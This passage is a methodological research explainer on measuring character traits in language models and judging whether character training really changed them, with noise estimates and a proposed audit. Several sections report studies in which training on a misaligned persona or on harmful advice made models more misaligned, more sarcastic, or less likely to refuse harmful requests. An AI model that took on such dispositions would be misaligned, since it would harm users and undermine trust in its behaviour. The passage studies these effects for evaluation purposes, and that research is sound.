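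The models' self-descriptions predicted these results poorly. In a larger comparison of eight models, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score for kindness but came sixth, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave itself the lowest score but came third. A context profile based on self-descriptions could therefore be perfectly repeatable and still fail to predict the models' replies.

### Measuring traits from activations

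Researchers can also look for preferences in a model's activations. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations as it read about that outcome alone. In larger models, these predictions were almost as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This suggests the models represent something like the value of an outcome before they compare it with another. A stricter test would train the formula on choices in one context and check whether it predicts choices in another.

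Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use activations to measure the Big Five traits. For each trait, they give a model one prompt that encourages the trait, one that discourages it and one that is neutral. They average the activations for each prompt over many inputs, then calculate how far the neutral average lies along the line from the discouraging one to the encouraging one. A judge model scores only the replies to the two extreme prompts. The trait score is

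score = low score + position × (high score − low score)

If the judge gives the discouraged replies 20 points and the encouraged ones 90, and the neutral activations lie 60% of the way along the line, the trait score is 20 + 0.6 × 70, or 62.

Ma and colleagues report that these scores are much more stable than questionnaire scores when the wording or the assigned role changes. That would be an advantage over a forced choice, where a small change can flip the answer when the options are nearly tied. But some of the stability may come from the arithmetic, because if a new role shifts all three sets of activations by the same amount, the shift cancels out even if it changes how the model writes. The scores still depend on the researchers' prompts and on a judge.

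For context profiles, the position on the line is more useful than the final score because it can be calculated without a judge. Researchers could build a line from playful to methodical and measure a model's position on it for code and for fiction, without telling the model to choose a trait. If the model moved toward methodical on code and toward playful on fiction, matching its choices in the test, the judge's habits could not fully explain its profile. This would not show whether the model has a preference or is playing a role, since a role would presumably be represented in its activations too.

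## Detecting a real change after character training

Researchers measure the effect of character training by subtracting a trait's score before training from its score after. Even without a published rerun, we can estimate how much noise alone would change the score and compare the published results with that estimate.

### Three models before and after training

Maiya and colleagues trained their three small models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) on 11 personas, including humorous, sarcastic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. Each persona has a constitution, a list of roughly ten first-person statements about how it behaves.

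Before training, Qwen leaned toward methodical and formal traits, Llama toward colloquial ones, and Gemma toward excitable and enthusiastic ones. The average correlation between the models' trait rankings was 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, it was 0.87, and the scores were much more spread out. In Llama, the loving persona and the "flourishing" persona, which puts humanity's good first, both lowered traits such as arrogance. The misaligned persona became more argumentative and less remorseful.

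Maiya and colleagues see the fall in opposing traits as a sign that the models learned the spirit of a constitution, because the constitutions focus on desired behavior. But the loving constitution also explicitly mentions avoiding harshness and judgment. Some of the fall is also arithmetic, since if a dozen traits gain 100 points each, the other 132 must lose about nine points on average. Arithmetic can't explain a much larger fall for "arrogant", but the trained model may write gently whichever trait it picks, so the judge rarely credits "arrogant" with a win.

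The wider spread can look like a change in preferences. If every gap between traits grew by half, a trait with a score of 1150 would rise to 1225 without changing rank. Rescaling both sets of scores to the same spread before subtracting one from the other would remove this effect.

### How much of the convergence is just less noise

A wider spread of Elo scores makes a ranking more reliable, so the correlation between the models could have risen even if they had not become more alike. The size of this effect depends on the standard error of the scores, which is about 19 points if the researchers fit all the scores at once and about 53 if they updated them after every match.

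The table shows the two correlations corrected for noise, assuming that the three models' rankings are equally reliable and that the true scores after training have a standard deviation of 150 points.

| Standard error of a score | True spread before training | Reliability before → after | Corrected correlation before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 points | 50 points | 0.88 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.88 |
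| 19 points | 25 points | 0.64 → 0.98 | 0.69 → 0.88 |
| 53 points | 100 points | 0.78 → 0.89 | 0.56 → 0.98 |
| 53 points | 50 points | 0.47 → 0.89 | 0.93 → 0.98 |

In the first row, the models did converge, and the drop in noise accounts for only about 0.05 of the 0.43 rise. In the last row, the models already had nearly the same preferences before training, but noise made them look less alike. One rerun of each untrained model would rule out most of these possibilities.

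### The largest of 144 changes

Maiya and colleagues' charts of the five largest rises and falls would show large changes even if training had done nothing. If the difference between two runs has a standard error of 26 points, noise alone would make the largest rise among 144 changes about 70 points and the fifth largest about 49. The five largest falls would be similar in size. If the scores were updated after every match, the largest rise from noise would be nearly 200 points.

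The smallest change that counts as real therefore depends on when the researchers chose the trait. The table uses the smaller standard error and the usual 5% significance level.

| How the researchers chose the trait | Change needed for significance | Change the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Named before the test | 52 points | 74 points |
| Picked from all 144 afterward | 95 points | 117 points |

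A 60-point bar on one of the charts is therefore weak evidence of a real change, while one of 150 points would be hard to attribute to chance if the scores were fit all at once. These thresholds are slightly too low for traits that win or lose most of their matches.

The traits that rose most also suggest that the change was real. Lambert reports that training on the loving constitution raised "gentle" and "harmonious" the most. Both are among the dozen or so trait words, out of 144, that appear in that constitution in some form. If the changes were pure noise, the two largest rises would both come from that dozen less than 1% of the time. So training almost certainly moved Llama in the intended direction, whatever the exact size of the shifts.

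Comparing charts can also help, but only if their noise is independent. The charts for all of one model's personas subtract the same "before" scores, so a trait that scored too high by luck in that run will seem to fall under every persona. It is better to compare charts for the same persona under different instruction wordings, if each wording had its own run of the untrained model. Two such charts would share at least two of their five rising traits by chance only about 1% of the time.

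Naming the targets in advance avoids the selection problem. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution that included preferences for certain cheeses and for American companies. The trained models almost always chose these options, while the original model rarely did. This is clear evidence that training can instill a stated preference, though a preference for certain cheeses is much narrower than a trait such as gentleness.

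### A replication with too few trials

The blog post *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?* compares Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters before and after training them to be sycophantic. The trait-choice test used only 2,000 trials per model. The rankings before and after training correlated at 0.42 for the smaller model and 0.70 for the larger one. The post concludes that the smaller model is significantly more malleable, but the lack of a rerun undermines this conclusion.

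With 2,000 trials, each trait appears only about 28 times, and its score has a standard error of about 66 points if all the scores are fit at once. If an unchanged model were tested twice, its scores from the two runs would correlate at only about 0.70 if the true scores had a spread of 100 points, and at about 0.36 if they had a spread of 50. The post used standard Elo updates, which give similar figures with so few matches. The larger model's ranking may not have changed, and even the smaller model's correlation of 0.42 could be mostly due to noise.

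The traits that moved most support a real change only in the smaller model, where harmonious, mystical and poetic rose while systematic, analytical and logical fell. In the larger model, the list is incoherent: arrogant and enthusiastic rose while confident and critical fell. The author suggests that the larger model's stronger identity resisted the training, but noise would also produce an incoherent list.

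### Changes that the constitution did not ask for

A change can be larger than the noise and still have little to do with the constitution. *Persona Cartography* used a modified version of the same training method to raise or lower the Big Five traits, and also trained a control model whose constitution told it not to vary on any of them. The control training changed how often Llama 3.1 8B wrongly apologized when a user challenged a correct answer, by almost as much as training it to be more agreeable did. Comparing the trained model only with the original would attribute effects of the training process to the constitution.

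*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing models trained on harmful medical advice with models trained on correct advice. The comparison matters because even training on correct advice made Llama refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests.

*Side Effects of Character Training* measured unintended changes with EigenBench, in which models judge one another's replies. The paper tested Qwen 2.5 7B after training on each of 11 constitutions. Training raised the model's score on the constitution it was trained on by an average of 156 Elo points. The gain was largest for sycophancy, at 241 points, and only 15 points for goodness, perhaps because the original Qwen was already trained to be helpful and harmless.

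Training on sarcasm raised the misalignment score by 140 points, while training on misalignment itself raised it by 115. The paper highlights this as the most striking of 110 side effects, so selection could explain some of its size. But training on misalignment also raised the sarcasm score, and so did fine-tuning a larger Qwen model on harmful advice, which makes a real connection between the two traits more likely. A trait-choice test that checked only whether "sarcastic" had risen would miss this side effect.

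Chang and colleagues used EigenBench on Llama 3.1 8B with the same loving constitution and concluded that the training had worked. The six models in the comparison were also the judges, so the habits of GLM 4.5 Air, which judged the trait-choice test, cannot explain the result. However, the trained Llama was one of those six judges.

### Separating training from the prompt

A trait-choice test gives the trained model a system prompt, so its results reflect both the training and the prompt. *Side Effects of Character Training* tried to separate the two using three versions of Qwen, trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned. The researchers gave each version each of the three constitutions as a system prompt, scored all nine combinations on each constitution, and calculated how much of the variation came from the training and how much from the prompt.

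| Quality scored | Share from training | Share from prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcasm | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misalignment | 42.6% | 57.4% |

The researchers conclude that the loving model resists prompts that conflict with its character, while a loving prompt can undo most of the misaligned model's character. This would be good for safety. The scores for the individual combinations support this conclusion better than the percentages do, because the 95.2% describes all three models' lovingness scores and would be just as high if the misaligned model stayed unloving under a loving prompt.

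The calculation also leaves out the interaction, meaning any difference in how much changing the prompt affects each model. The claim that one model resists prompts and another doesn't is a claim about an interaction. Suppose a loving model scores 0 on misalignment under either of two prompts, while a misaligned model scores 100 under a misaligned prompt and 20 under a loving one. Training accounts for 53% of the variation, the prompt for 24% and the interaction for another 24%. Without the interaction, the shares become 69% for training and 31% for the prompt, and the result no longer shows that the prompt affected only the misaligned model.

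The exact percentages also deserve little weight because they come from only nine scores. If those scores were pure noise, every split between training and prompt would be equally likely, and training's share would be 95% or more about one time in 20. The large average effect of training in the rest of the study makes pure noise unlikely. Running each combination a second time would separate the interaction from noise.

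Prompting isn't a good substitute for training in such experiments, either. Training Qwen on the mathematical constitution raised its score for that constitution by 223 points, while giving the untrained model the same text as a prompt lowered the score by 26.

### Telling a model to break character

Maiya and colleagues also tested whether a trained persona persists when the model is told to drop it. They had the models answer 500 prompts, then repeated every prompt with each of eight added instructions, such as to stop role-playing or to answer in a neutral tone. They then used the same kind of classifier as in their two-turn test to predict which of the 11 personas each reply came from.

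Character training gave higher average scores than two methods that take less compute: putting the constitution in the system prompt, and activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations toward a persona as it writes. Prompted personas often reverted to the ordinary assistant style. Steered personas persisted much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Within character training, adding the introspection stage gave better results than distillation alone.

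This test measures the persona in ordinary replies, without asking the model to choose a trait, so it helps confirm that training changed more than forced-choice answers. But its eight instructions call for different things. A sarcastic model that stays sarcastic is following the instruction to reply in the way that feels most like itself, but ignoring the instruction to reply in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The average over all eight counts both as robustness. Separate scores would show how much of that robustness is a stable default and how much is a failure to follow instructions.

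The classifier has no category for an ordinary assistant, so it must assign even a neutral reply to one of the personas. It also can't show whether a mild trait became slightly stronger, which a trait-choice test with enough trials could.

### An audit that could detect a real change

Kaplan's study is a useful template for a better test. He had each version of each model answer every question twice, and the two sets of answers on self-interest differed significantly in only two of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. He also wrote new questions for the two kinds of behavior that had changed most in a preliminary run. Effects selected for their size usually look too large, and on the new questions the effect on self-interest shrank from about 18 percentage points to 12.

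An audit of one persona in one model could work as follows:

1. Choose 30 traits with few near-synonyms. Using only the constitution, name six target traits and predict whether each will rise or fall.
2. Write six wordings of the instruction that human raters consider equivalent. Sort the user messages into five topics, with no more than one message per user.
3. Run the untrained model twice, with new messages the second time. Each run presents all 435 pairs of traits in both orders, with every wording and on every topic, which takes 26,100 trials. If the two rankings agree poorly, improve the test before training anything.
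4. Train one copy of the model on the persona's constitution and a control copy on a neutral one. Run both copies twice, using the same messages and software as for the untrained model.
5. Fit all the scores at once, with a term for the advantage of being listed first, as in *AI Revealed Preferences*.
6. Match each target trait against one rival in the coin-toss control, which assigns the trait at random.
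7. Let the model choose between the same six pairs in conversations of five replies, to see whether the change lasts.
8. Report each target's change relative to the control, next to the difference between the two untrained runs, both overall and by topic. Treat large changes in other traits as leads to test again with new messages.

Suppose "gentle" rises by 120 points after training on the loving constitution and by 40 after the control training, while the two untrained runs differ by 10. The constitution then accounts for about 80 points. If the gain over the control is 150 points for personal advice but 10 for code, the researchers should report that too, because someone who uses the model only for code would hardly notice the change.

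The table estimates the cost. Steps 6 and 7 use 400 conversations per pair for each model, enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in how often a trait wins.

| Part of the audit | Calculation | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 26,100 trials × 2 runs × 3 models | 156,600 |
| Assigned traits | 6 pairs × 400 replies × 3 models | 7,200 |
| Longer conversations | 6 pairs × 400 conversations × 5 replies × 3 models | 36,000 |
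| Total | | 199,800 |

This is about twice as many replies as Krishna and colleagues collected from all their models. If the trials are independent, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a 29-point change in a target trait overall, or a 74-point change on a single topic, after correcting for the number of comparisons. The audit would be less sensitive if the trials were correlated. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Tripling the variance here would raise the two thresholds to about 50 and 129 points.

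Models that can reason before answering need testing with reasoning on and off. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B after training in which three quarters of the examples contained harmful advice. With reasoning on, its answers about self-interest had barely changed, but with reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often than the model trained on correct advice. A trait-choice test that used only one setting could similarly miss most of what training had changed. Testing both settings would double the number of replies.

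The audit would establish how training changed one copy of the model, but training again from a different random starting point could give a different result. In Kaplan's experiments, such copies behaved similarly, though measurements of their internal activations differed more. Supporting a claim about the training method would require several copies, each adding 66,600 replies.
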